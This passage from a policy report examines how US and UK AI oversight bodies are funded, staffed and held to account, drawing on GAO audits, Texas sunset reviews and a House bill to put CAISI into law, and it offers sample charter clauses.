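Agencies were told to appoint Chief AI Officers, but most requested little or no money specifically for them. Stanford HAI searched the 2025 budget requests of 266 agencies and found that 65% did not address AI activities specifically. Of the 94 that did, 60 gave AI its own line. Agencies outside the Defense Department that sought money for their AI officer's operations requested an average of $270,000, roughly the cost of one senior employee with benefits. The Defense Department requested $435 million. Only 20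 agencies requested staff to support the officer, and none except Defense requested more than nine.

The Commerce Department called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement. Most large agencies still published their plans, so unfunded mandates can evidently produce documents, though these are often thin.

The budget figures probably understate what agencies spent, because most officers may have drawn on the budgets of their other posts. The president's 2025 budget was also awkwardly timed, since it came out in March 2024, the same month as the memorandum that set the duties.

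### Authorization and appropriation

In the US Congress, an authorization permits spending on a purpose, and an appropriation provides the money. The amounts often differ. For 2024, Congress had authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation and appropriated about $9.1 billion. Congress also appropriates hundreds of billions of dollars a year for programs whose authorizations have expired.

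A permanent statute and an evenly divided board did not protect the Office of Technology Assessment from a single year's spending decision. Congress created the office in 1972 to advise members on science and technology, under a board of six Democrats and six Republicans. It had a budget of about $20 million a year and produced some 750 reports. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut Congress's own spending stopped funding it, and it closed that September. Congress never repealed the statute, but later attempts to restore the funding failed.

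CAISI is in the opposite position, with money but no statute. For 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million on expanding that work through the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. Because "up to" sets only a maximum, NIST could have complied without spending anything on the center. The wording comes from a report on the spending law, and the Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* that such reports do not bind an agency when the law itself provides a lump sum.

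The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies pay for new technology. Transformer spreads the loan over two years, puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, and reports that Britain's institute has almost six times as much. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leaves out the loan and reports that the British institute has eight times as much. Both ratios imply that the British institute receives between $80 million and $90 million a year.

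CAISI's funding also depends on the budget of its parent agency, NIST. For 2026 the administration requested $831.9 million for NIST, a decrease of about $628 million, or 43%, according to NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Congress instead gave the agency's main research account $392 million more than the year before. Managers who do not know whether their agency's budget will be cut this deeply or increased will find it hard to promise anyone a three-year post.

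Funding for fiscal year 2027 was also uncertain. In April 2026, members of the House signed a letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), asking appropriators to fund NIST's AI work in full. Six weeks after the fiscal year began on October 1, the Senate's version of the spending bill was still a draft awaiting committee debate, as the date on the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) shows. When a bill is late, Congress usually passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's rate and bars most new projects. A charter that took effect in October could therefore require a body to start work it is not yet allowed to fund.

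### Four ways to fund an oversight body

| Funding model | Example | Steadiness | Independence from politicians | Risk of capture by industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | CAISI | Low | Low | Low, though companies can lobby the appropriators |
| Multi-year settlement | UK AI Security Institute | Fairly high | Moderate, since ministers can move money | Low |
| Industry fees | FDA drug reviews | High between renewals | Moderate | Highest, especially with few payers |
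| Funding outside the yearly budget | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | High until 2025 | High only under a friendly director | Low |

The UK government's June 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets through March 2029. The AI Security Institute gets its money through its department, so it can plan further ahead than CAISI. But the settlement goes to the department, and ministers can shift money to other priorities. A new government could also reopen the plans.

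The FDA now charges more than $4 million to review a drug application with clinical data, and fees fund roughly two-thirds of its drug program. To guard against cutting its own contribution as the fees grew, Congress allows the FDA to collect them only if appropriations for drug review stay above a minimum. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, after the agency has negotiated its goals with the industry, and the agency risks losing much of its staff if a renewal fails.

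Capture would be a greater risk for an AI body than for the FDA. The FDA has hundreds of fee payers, and no single one can do it much harm, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. If five of them paid equal shares and one stopped developing such models, the body would lose a fifth of its income. A compulsory fee based on revenue would at least prevent a company from withholding money after an unwelcome report.

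New York may provide the first American example of AI oversight funded by the companies being supervised. The state's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, places a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which recovers its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises. If the department charges AI developers in the same way, the office will not have to compete with schools and hospitals for state funding each year. But only a few companies would bear the cost, and they would have good reason to dispute the charges.

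The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 after the financial crisis, has an unusual funding arrangement. Its director asks the Federal Reserve each year for whatever amount is "reasonably necessary", up to a cap in the statute. Lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's rule that money may leave the Treasury only through appropriations made by law. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the argument, seven to two. Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it.

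The arrangement survived in court but did not protect the bureau from a hostile president. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the bureau's funding cap from 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, to 6.5%. The administration then argued that the bureau could not legally draw any money because the Federal Reserve was making losses. A federal judge rejected that argument in December 2025, and Vought requested $145 million the following month.

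The bureau's designers protected it from appropriators who might refuse it money, but not from a director who refused to request any. To avoid this problem, an AI body funded outside appropriations would need a fixed yearly transfer that does not depend on a request. Congress would be giving up much of its control over an untested body, and might reasonably prefer to wait until the body has a record. In the meantime, it could appropriate money that remains available for three years, as is common for research, which would at least protect work already under way from a late budget.

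### Hiring people who can test models

Funding is of little use if an oversight body cannot hire. The usual limit on US civil service salaries is a little under $200,000 a year, while experienced researchers at the leading AI companies often earn several times that. Britain's AI institute adds a technical allowance to normal civil service pay and has advertised posts at up to about £145,000, still far less than the companies offer. The US and British bodies therefore rely on people who want to do public work and can afford the pay cut.

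Ordinary federal hiring is slow because managers must rank applicants through a formal competition. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the ranking when skills are scarce. Of the 42 agencies whose AI plans Stanford HAI studied, 17 named special hiring powers of this kind that they planned to use. Direct hiring does not speed up the security clearances that testers need for classified work.

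CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, shows that an agency can lose staff much faster than it can replace them. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, quit or were dismissed after President Trump returned to office (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). The acting director later planned to hire about 300 people, most of whom were still waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

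CAISI's losses have been among its senior staff. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Some observers think that closer ties to the president could bring the center prominence and money, but the move would leave it with fewer senior people to run its tests.

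Burns's removal points to a wider hiring problem, since most people who know how to test the newest models have worked for a company that makes them. An oversight body needs their expertise, but if it hires them it has to manage their loyalties and shareholdings. Requiring them to sell their shares and stay out of evaluations of their former employer's models for a year or two seems better than refusing to hire them, although a small body's best tester may then be unable to work on its most important model.

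Congress can also limit hiring directly. The House bill to put CAISI into law caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center may employ. Roll Call reported that the sponsor proposed removing the cap, then withdrew the proposal, conceding that the right number was unclear. A statutory cap is hard to change, and a yearly budget already limits how many people a body can employ.

### Computing power and access to models

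Testing a model takes computing power because testers run thousands of attempts, and the model often works for hours on each. Britain's institute has priority use of public supercomputers. A body without its own machines can rent them or run its tests on the developer's servers. If it uses the developer's servers, the developer pays for the computing and may be able to see what the testers are trying.

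CAISI has done more with its budget through partnerships, such as the one with Scale AI that led to the DualChem chemistry test. These partnerships are cheap, but Scale AI also sells services to AI developers, and the center has less control over the timing of the work. Bednar found that agencies with more contract managers, a rough measure of reliance on contractors, finished rules slightly more slowly.

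More funding does not give an oversight body access that a company refuses to provide. Testers learn most from a version of a model without its safety training and from the written reasoning the model produces before an answer, and only the developer can supply these. CAISI and the British institute both get them through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a description of CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation, so the public cannot easily tell what the companies have promised.

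### A well-funded institute without a statute

Britain's AI Safety Institute is the best available test of whether an oversight body needs statutory mandates and deadlines, because it has had neither. The government created it in November 2023 from a taskforce set up earlier that year with an initial £100 million. In May 2024 the institute published its first test results and released Inspect, free software that other organizations now use to run their own evaluations. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models.

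The institute gained access to models more slowly. Several leading companies agreed at a summit in November 2023 that governments should be able to test new models before release, but by the following spring they had reportedly given the institute little access. Access later improved, and the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. Companies still decide which models to share, how early and in what form. The institute also shares many of its findings with companies privately and has no duty to publish, so outsiders cannot judge how much of its work is good.

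In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and ministers said they would give the institute a basis in law. Two years later, in the summer of 2026, Transformer still described the institute as having no direct regulatory powers.

The comparison with CAISI suggests that funding matters more than legal form, since neither body has a statute and the British one has more than three times the staff. But the British institute has also had political backing. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Two cases are not enough to separate the effect of funding from that of political backing. The British record does show that a body can deliver without deadlines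 while its government supports it, but the institute has not yet operated under a government that doesn't.

### What a testing program would cost

A rough budget shows whether a charter's duties are affordable. Suppose Congress adopts the earlier draft duty to test the ten most widely used models, and changes to the list bring the total to 15 reports a year. Each report covers cyberattacks, chemical weapons and biological weapons, and four testers spend six weeks on each subject. A full-time employee costs $300,000 a year including benefits, equipment and office space, or about $6,500 for each of 46 working weeks. All these figures are assumptions.

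| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testers for one report | 12 people × 6 weeks × $6,500 | $468,000 |
| Computing and use of the model | Assumed | $200,000 |
| Outside specialists | Assumed | $130,000 |
| One report | Sum of the above | about $0.8 million |
| 15 reports | 15 × $0.8 million | $12 million |
| Inventing and renewing tests | 20 people, plus $2 million for computing | $8 million |
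| Guidance, agreements, security and management | 15 people | $4.5 million |
| Total for a year | | $24.5 million |

The program needs about 59 people, 24 of whom run the tests. The fixed costs, shown in the two rows before the total, come to $12.5 million. With the $15 million that CAISI has in 2026, a body built this way could afford three reports. With $10 million, it could not cover its fixed costs and would probably stop developing new tests, since outsiders would not notice for a year or two.

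If testers let AI agents work for days in realistic networks, so that computing costs $1 million per report, the total rises to $36.5 million. If the body has to pay $500,000 per employee, it rises to about $36 million, and with both changes to about $48 million. CAISI tests models with much less money, presumably by testing fewer dangers each time and drawing on NIST's staff and its partners. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the sponsor of the House bill has said the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, but for a longer list of duties.

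A drafter cannot make later Congresses pay, but can make a shortfall visible and connect the duties to the money:

> The Director shall publish each year an estimate of what each duty in this Act will cost. If Congress provides less than the total, the Director may test fewer models in proportion to the shortfall, and shall within 30 days publish the names of the models left out. The Director may hire technical staff without a competitive ranking and may pay them up to the salary of the Vice President. The Center may not accept money from a company whose models it tests, except through a fee that Congress has set for all such companies.

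US law already caps pay for some specialist posts at the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000. The clause gives the Director an honest alternative to publishing 15 thin reports, and it lets voters and companies see which models nobody in government has examined. A Director could inflate the estimate to excuse doing less, so it should list staff and computing separately for someone else to check. The clause also gives a hostile Congress an easy way to shrink the program, because halving the budget would lawfully halve the testing.

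## Holding the body to account with reports, audits and sunset reviews

A body with money, staff and a protected director can still neglect its work, so its charter also has to give legislators a way to find out. They can require the body to report on itself, send in outside auditors, or add a sunset clause, which ends the body on a set date unless they renew it. A scheduled examination, called a sunset review, usually comes before that date. Reviews seem to bring modest improvements, mostly in the early years. Expiry dates get legislators' attention, but they also give power over the body to anyone who can block the renewal bill.

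### What reports and audits can detect

An annual report takes few resources to produce and gives a committee something to ask about at a hearing. Its weakness is that the body chooses what goes into it, so legislators usually cannot tell what was left out, even though they can see whether the report was late.

An auditor can find omissions by comparing what a body reports with what it was supposed to report. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the lists of AI uses that 20 agencies had compiled. Only five agencies gave full information on every use. The other 15 lists had gaps or errors, such as failing to state what stage a system had reached, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Simply counting the lists would not have revealed these problems.

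Audits can also reveal gaps in an agency's work that it would not mention in its own annual report. In April 2026 GAO reported that the four agencies it had sampled lacked policies for collecting lessons from their AI purchases, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026).

GAO also follows up. Its 2023 audit made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and its website shows the status of each. The Department of Homeland Security submitted a newer list of AI uses to show it had fixed the problem, but the auditors found gaps in that list too and kept the recommendation open. The departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Energy and the Interior expected to finish various tasks between September 2024 and January 2025. By July 2025 agencies had carried out only four of the 35 recommendations, none of them at those departments, according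 to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Even that count of four is generous. GAO had recommended that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publish a schedule for its AI guidance. OMB replied that Executive Order 14110 already contained one, and in July 2024 GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. President Trump revoked the order six months later, yet GAO still included the recommendation in its 2025 count.

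Auditors can recommend changes but cannot order them. OMB officials declined to meet with GAO's staff for the 2025 report, and OMB did not respond when GAO asked for comments on the draft.

At an AI testing institute, an auditor could check fairly easily whether the staff ran the tests they described and whether the published results match the records. Judging whether the tests were any good is much harder. The auditor could ask a developer for a model with a known dangerous ability and see whether the institute's testers find that ability. GAO would need specialists for this kind of audit and would have to recruit them from the same small pool as the institute. If Congress put the testing unit inside GAO to protect it from the president, GAO would be auditing itself, so the charter would have to name another reviewer.

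### How reporting duties pile up

The 2025 GAO report is mainly an inventory of 94 current AI requirements that apply across the US government, taken from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. It gives each requirement's source, responsible office and any due date. GAO did not judge whether agencies had met the requirements, but that judgment depends on having an inventory like this.

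The inventory shows how many duties have no date. This table covers the White House offices, the Commerce Department and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies. Most of the other requirements apply to federal agencies in general.

| Responsible office | Requirements | Without a due date |
|---|---|---|
| The President, through the National AI Initiative | 1 | 1 |
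| Office of Management and Budget | 15 | 4 |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | 9 | 5 |
| Commerce Department and its AI advisory committee | 10 | 8 |
| General Services Administration | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 19 |

Commerce, CAISI's parent department, has the largest number without dates. They include the duty to support technical standards for trustworthy AI.

Duties also outlive their purpose. President Trump's 2019 order on AI required a White House committee to advise the National Council for the American Worker on AI and jobs. That council no longer exists, but the duty remains on the list because the order is still in effect. Other duties recur for a long time, such as OMB's duty to update its guidance on the government's use of AI every two years until April 2037.

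Each recurring report may be reasonable by itself, but together they take up the time of the people who do the work. A busy committee also has little reason to open a report that arrives every year whether or not anything has changed. Officials who suspect that nobody reads it will tend to copy last year's text.

Under the *Texas Sunset Act*, part of the Texas Government Code, an agency due for review must list every report that a statute requires of it and judge whether each is still needed. The reviewers then recommend whether to keep each one.

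Congress can also give a reporting duty an end date, as it did for OMB's yearly briefings on AI contracts, which stop in December 2027. But end dates can also end useful requirements. A 2022 statute protected agencies' public lists of AI uses when the administration changed in 2025, but it requires the lists for only five years, until early 2028.

### A Texas sunset review, step by step

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* traces the sunset idea in federal law to a 1972 act under which advisory committees end after two years unless the government renews them or a statute sets another period. Common Cause, a citizens' group, developed the idea in Colorado, which passed the first state sunset law in 1976. Texas followed in 1977 and still runs one of the best-documented systems.

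The Texas legislature writes an abolition date into the law of each agency it wants reviewed. A review then takes almost two years.

1. The agency sends a self-evaluation to the Sunset Advisory Commission by September 1 of the odd-numbered year before its abolition date. The commission has ten legislators and two public members.
2. The commission's staff, who numbered about 30 in 2017, verify the self-evaluation. They interview people, take confidential comments and consult the state auditor, then publish a report with recommendations.
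3. The commission holds a public hearing at which the agency responds and anyone may testify.
4. At a second meeting, the commission votes on whether to recommend continuing, changing, merging or abolishing the agency.
5. The commission has a bill drafted, and the legislature considers it in the session that begins the following January. Legislators can rewrite it like any other bill.
6. If the bill passes, the agency typically gets another 12 years. If no bill passes, the law abolishes the agency, which has up to one year to wind up its business.

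The reviewers must first consider whether the public still needs the agency. They also examine whether it has achieved its goals, whether it duplicates another agency, and whether a less restrictive method would protect the public equally well. Their criteria now include how the agency oversees its own use of AI.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 agencies and other entities due for review over 12 years, an average of 22 every two years. Since 1977 the commission has reviewed 603 agencies and programs, counting repeat reviews. The state abolished 42 of them (7%) and merged 54 (9%). The commission also claims $1.1 billion in savings and added revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on it.

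The commission calculates the savings itself, and much of the total is a forecast. After the 2025 session it added $135 million in savings expected over the next five years. Nearly all of that depends on its staff's estimate that the prison system will save about $150 million by placing inmates in rehabilitation programs sooner. The other recommendations that affect the budget cost money. Even if the full $1.1 billion is real, it averages about $27 million a year, a tiny share of a large state's budget.

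Other counts of abolished agencies differ. Texas Policy Research's *Understanding the Sunset Advisory Commission in Texas*, a think tank's critique, credits the commission with abolishing more than 80 agencies. It seems to have counted mergers as abolitions, because the two totals in 2017 were 38 and 46. The think tank complains that agencies write flattering self-evaluations, that organized lobbies drown out the public, and that legislators merge weak agencies when they should close them. The last complaint assumes that the goal is smaller government, but a merger can be a success if the goal is better work.

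The legislature has enacted about 80% of the commission's statutory recommendations since 2001, and 76% of its statutory and funding recommendations in 2025. *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill, 2017), published by the state comptroller's office, compares the commission's record with a passage rate of around 20% for bills in general. The comparison favors the commission, because ten legislators have already worked on each sunset bill and an agency closes if its bill fails.

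When legislators let an agency expire, they may keep its work. In 2025 Texas legislators passed neither of two bills to continue the Texas Lottery Commission, which the reviewers had found passive and without a clear vision. The agency ended on September 1, but a separate law moved the lottery to the state's licensing department and gave it a new expiry date in 2029.

### What research on the states found

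Thirty-six states adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1982. Kearney's *Sunset* (1990) reviewed the published research and surveyed those states in 1988 and 1989. Kearney found that the laws had ended some agencies, but thought the many changes to agencies' work and procedures were more important.

Most terminations came in the first six years. Common Cause counted 271 boards and agencies that states had ended by then. Kearney's article gives a total of 325 by January 1989, only 54 more in nearly seven years. The first reviews probably removed the boards that nobody would defend, leaving fewer easy targets for later ones.

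Surveys of participants are favorable but weak evidence. In a Common Cause survey kept by the Alaska Legislature, two-thirds of respondents in sunset states named efficiency and accountability as the main benefits, but Common Cause had promoted the laws and respondents had often worked on the reviews. Legislators could document savings in at least one-sixth of the states that conducted reviews, which suggests that many of the others could not. March (1982), in *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976-1981*, describes five years of trial and error before the process became cost-effective.

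Many states have abandoned sunset reviews. In a 2001 survey described in the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006), 32 of the 45 states that responded had adopted a sunset process at some point, and half of those had since eliminated it. South Carolina stopped in 1998 after finding that reviews cost far more than the state gained by closing programs. Alabama's legislature had taken on so many reviews at once that it could not do them seriously. Florida repealed its sunset law in 2011, according to the Mercatus Center.

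The number of states that still have sunset laws depends on the definition. The Mercatus Center's table for 2010 includes 33 states, about twice as many as the 2001 survey found with a working process. The Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, a 2023 survey, separates laws that cover every agency from laws that cover only licensing boards or let reviewers choose their subjects. It also has a category for states that only put expiry clauses in selected programs. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that broad review requirements have become more popular over the past two decades.

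The most ambitious statistical study is by Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, who used state data from 1963 to 2022. They measured economic output, which says little about whether an agency does its job well. One of their methods, difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of a law as

(change in adopting states after adoption) − (change in other states over the same period).

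The method works only if both groups would have followed the same path without the law. The two researchers also compared adopting states with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before adoption.

Their average estimate is that output per person rose by about 27%, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption. That is hard to believe. The Texas commission's claimed savings come to roughly a dollar a year per Texan. Lighter regulation could raise output without saving the state money, but a gain this large from reviewing agencies would make sunset laws one of the most powerful economic policies ever tried. Because 36 states adopted sunset laws within six years, few were left for comparison after 1982. Anything else that favored the adopters in those years, such as an oil boom, could look like an effect of the law.

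Quandt's own summary for the Archbridge Institute, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, is more cautious than the headline figure. Excluding states without a good match makes the average effect meaningfully smaller. Some groups of states show small or negative effects, and the gains tend to taper off about five years after adoption. Quandt suggests that early reviews clear a backlog of low-value agencies and that the surviving agencies then learn how to pass reviews. This explanation fits the early burst of terminations. Quandt also works for the Cicero Institute, which advocates sunset rules.

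The Maine Wire (2022), an opinionated news site, cites a 2016 study of all 50 states as finding that sunset provisions are the most important policy for reducing a state's regulation. Even if that is right, having fewer rules does not show that an oversight body does its job.

Reviews may also favor well-connected agencies. *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* (1997) found that an agency's age and floor debate in the legislature helped predict whether the state would renew it, and that agencies with influence and organized supporters could easily resist change. An AI regulator's survival might therefore depend on the companies it supervises, which would be the best-organized group at its hearings.

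### Is it the review or the threat?

A Texas sunset review combines an inspection with a threat of closure. If the inspection alone could produce the benefits, a drafter would have little reason to include the threat.

Some evidence from Texas favors the view that sunset reviews work through the inspection itself rather than the threat of abolition. In the 2025 cycle, the commission's results included 100 changes to statutes, seven funding recommendations and 106 directives that told agencies to change their management. The directives needed no new law, so about half of the changes did not depend on a renewal bill passing. In 2025 the commission also directed four river authorities, which the process cannot abolish, to improve their planning and contracting. But the commission's count does not show whether agencies did what it told them to do. An agency may also comply because the reviewers'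 colleagues in the legislature control its budget.

The threat of abolition appears to get more recommendations adopted than GAO's audits do, but the figures measure different things. Texas legislators enacted about three-quarters of their sunset commission's recommendations within one session, while federal agencies carried out 11% of GAO's AI recommendations in 19 months. The Texas figure counts legislators' votes on proposals from their own colleagues, and the GAO figure counts work by agencies. Nineteen months is also a short time for agencies to act on an audit, and a change of president interrupted that period.

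The threat of termination probably works mainly on the legislature. An expiry date forces busy legislators to attend to an agency they would otherwise ignore, and it gives them a bill to which they can attach improvements. Quandt argues that sunset laws become symbolic without a credible threat of termination, and that states without one made only marginal gains. The statistical study compared different kinds of sunset law, all with some form of expiry, so it cannot show what reviews would achieve alone. A better test would compare states that kept the reviews but dropped the expiry dates with states that kept both.

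### When renewal becomes a bargaining tool

The threat of expiry gives power to anyone who can block the renewal bill, including people who have no complaint about the agency. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, or four boards that license mental health professionals. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state senate, had held up the renewal to pressure the house into passing bills on property taxes and on transgender people's use of bathrooms. The governor then called a special session for July with the boards at the top of its agenda.

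Legislators renewed the boards that summer, and the bills on taxes and bathrooms failed. No doctor lost a license, so the direct harm was small, but the boards' survival had become leverage in a dispute unrelated to their performance. The state had also needed a short special session in 2009, after the renewal bill for its transportation department failed.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. It expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived it only through short-term spending laws, and it has lapsed twice, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The current extension runs until December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups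 urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the law itself. A House committee unanimously backed renewing it to 2035, and a Senate bill for a ten-year renewal has sponsors from both parties. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal unless it includes his amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul would have needed a majority to get the amendment if the law had no expiry date, but because it does, a single chairman can hold up the whole law. Business groups have tried to get around him by asking Congress to put the renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information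 sharing law*, 2026).

The damage so far seems limited. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organizations from starting, and had distracted lawmakers from other work on cybersecurity. A testing institute might suffer more, because its staff can leave for better-paid jobs as the expiry date approaches, and companies may hesitate to sign agreements with a body that could soon close.

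Congress also lets many expiry dates pass without consequences. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counts 1,447 funding authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. Congress still provided $494 billion for 512 of them, because a program usually keeps its legal powers after its funding authorization expires, and legislators can still appropriate money for it. The cyber law was different because the legal protection was in the text that expired.

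A drafter therefore has to be clear about what expires. If only the authorization of funding ends, experience suggests that Congress will often keep paying and skip the review. Ending the body's powers is a real threat, but the body could then be lost by accident.

### Choosing a review for an AI body

Most US agencies eventually end even without an expiry date, so a charter does not need one to make closure possible. It can usefully ensure that someone examines the body at sensible times. These are the main choices.

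| Choice | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Review without expiry | Cannot close the body by accident | Legislators can ignore the findings |
| Review after a change in AI capabilities | Comes when the charter is most likely to be out of date | Needs a trigger that nobody can easily manipulate |
| Short fixed cycle | Catches an outdated charter sooner | Takes staff from their work more often |
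| Termination by default | Forces legislators to act | Lets a few opponents close the body |
| Continuation by default | Keeps tests and staff in place | Weak bodies can survive through neglect |

Whether a body closes or continues by default can greatly change its chance of survival. Suppose that renewing a US body needs the agreement of the House, a Senate committee, the full Senate and the president, and that each independently supports the body with a probability of 90%. If the body closes by default, its chance of renewal is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and its chance of surviving three renewals is about 28%. If it continues by default, it closes only if all four want to close it, a chance of one in 10,000. In practice, politicians in the same party tend to agree, so the true gap is smaller, but it would still be large.

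Termination by default makes most sense for a regulator that politicians cannot otherwise control, such as one whose leaders are legally protected from dismissal, because a renewal vote gives elected officials a regular say over it. This reason has weakened in the United States since *Slaughter*, because a president can now replace the leaders of most regulators. Expiry also suits a single untested power better than a whole body. For example, Congress could give a regulator a five-year power to block model releases, which could lapse without stopping the regulator's other work.

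Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that laws with an end date may have political drawbacks but should be the rule in certain well-defined areas. AI oversight is plausibly one of them, because legislators writing a charter today know little about what the technology will require in five years. But a body closed by accident would be hard to rebuild, because its staff would scatter and its series of comparable tests would be interrupted.

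One compromise is to make expiry depend on the result of a review. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes this for major US regulations, with inspectors general periodically comparing each rule's actual costs and benefits with the agency's predictions. Manns recommends starting with a pilot study. For an AI body, this would keep a sound institute from closing by accident, but an administration that wanted to close the body would try to influence who reviewed it.

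The 12-year Texas cycle is too long for AI. An oversight body founded on that cycle in 2014 would have its first review in 2026, with duties written years before chatbots came into general use. But a full review takes almost two years, so a four-year cycle would keep the body under review almost half the time. A shorter cycle needs a lighter review, such as a few months' work on a short list of questions. The first review should also wait until the body has had time to produce results. A regulator needs about three years to finish a contested rule, so reviewers would have little to judge after 18 months.

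Advances in AI capabilities could trigger a review between the regular ones. The cyber law again shows why. Daniel thinks its 2015 definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that legislators should add things like distillation attacks, in which one developer copies another's model by training on its answers. The trigger has to be something outsiders can observe, because a phrase such as "a significant advance in AI" would leave the decision to whoever wanted or feared a review. One measurable trigger is the leading models scoring close to the maximum on the institute's existing tests. Scores can also rise because the questions have leaked, but then the institute needs new tests too.

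The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, sets no expiry date for the Commission's AI Office, but it requires the Commission to evaluate the office by August 2028, including whether it has enough powers and resources. An outside evaluator would be more convincing, because the Commission is partly judging its own decisions about the office's staff and budget.

For an American testing institute, continuation by default with regular outside reviews seems the better choice, since the institute compels nobody and its work gains value from continuity. A section based on that choice might read:

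> The Director shall send Congress a report each year that lists every duty in this Act the Center did not complete, every model it could not obtain and every audit recommendation it has not carried out. The Comptroller General shall publish a review of the Center three years after this section takes effect and every four years after that. The Comptroller General shall also begin a review within 90 days after the best publicly available model scores above 90% on at least half of the Center's tests. Each review shall recommend whether Congress should continue, change or close the Center, and whether each report this Act requires is still useful. The committees that oversee the Center shall hold a public hearing within 120 days after each review. The Center shall continue unless Congress closes it by law.

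The Comptroller General heads GAO. The annual report covers only failures, so it stays short and is awkward to copy from the year before. A Director might still avoid the extra review by keeping a few tests that are too hard for any model, but the auditors could see that at the next regular review.

The hearing is the weakest part of the section. Courts will not make a committee hold one, so legislators who were content with a failing institute could ignore the review. Congress could add pressure by ending only the Director's authority to hire without competition if no hearing took place. That would give the institute's supporters a reason to demand the hearing, but it would also punish the institute for the committee's neglect.

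## Checking a draft charter: the House bill for a US AI center

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Based on the record of older agencies, the bill would probably get the Center founded on time. But outsiders would have trouble telling whether it did its work, because only five of the bill's 23 duties have a deadline or a result they could look for.

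### Where the bill stands

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on June 18, 2026. A week later the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to send it to the full House, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. Before the vote, the committee replaced the text with a substitute and then adopted three amendments.

In September 2024 the committee approved a similar bill that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had endorsed (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, 2024). That bill never became law, so committee approval and industry support are weak signs that this one will.

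As of mid-November, the American Institute of Physics tracking page *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on the bill after June 25. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and a member would have to introduce it again in the next Congress. Democrats will then have the majority, Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

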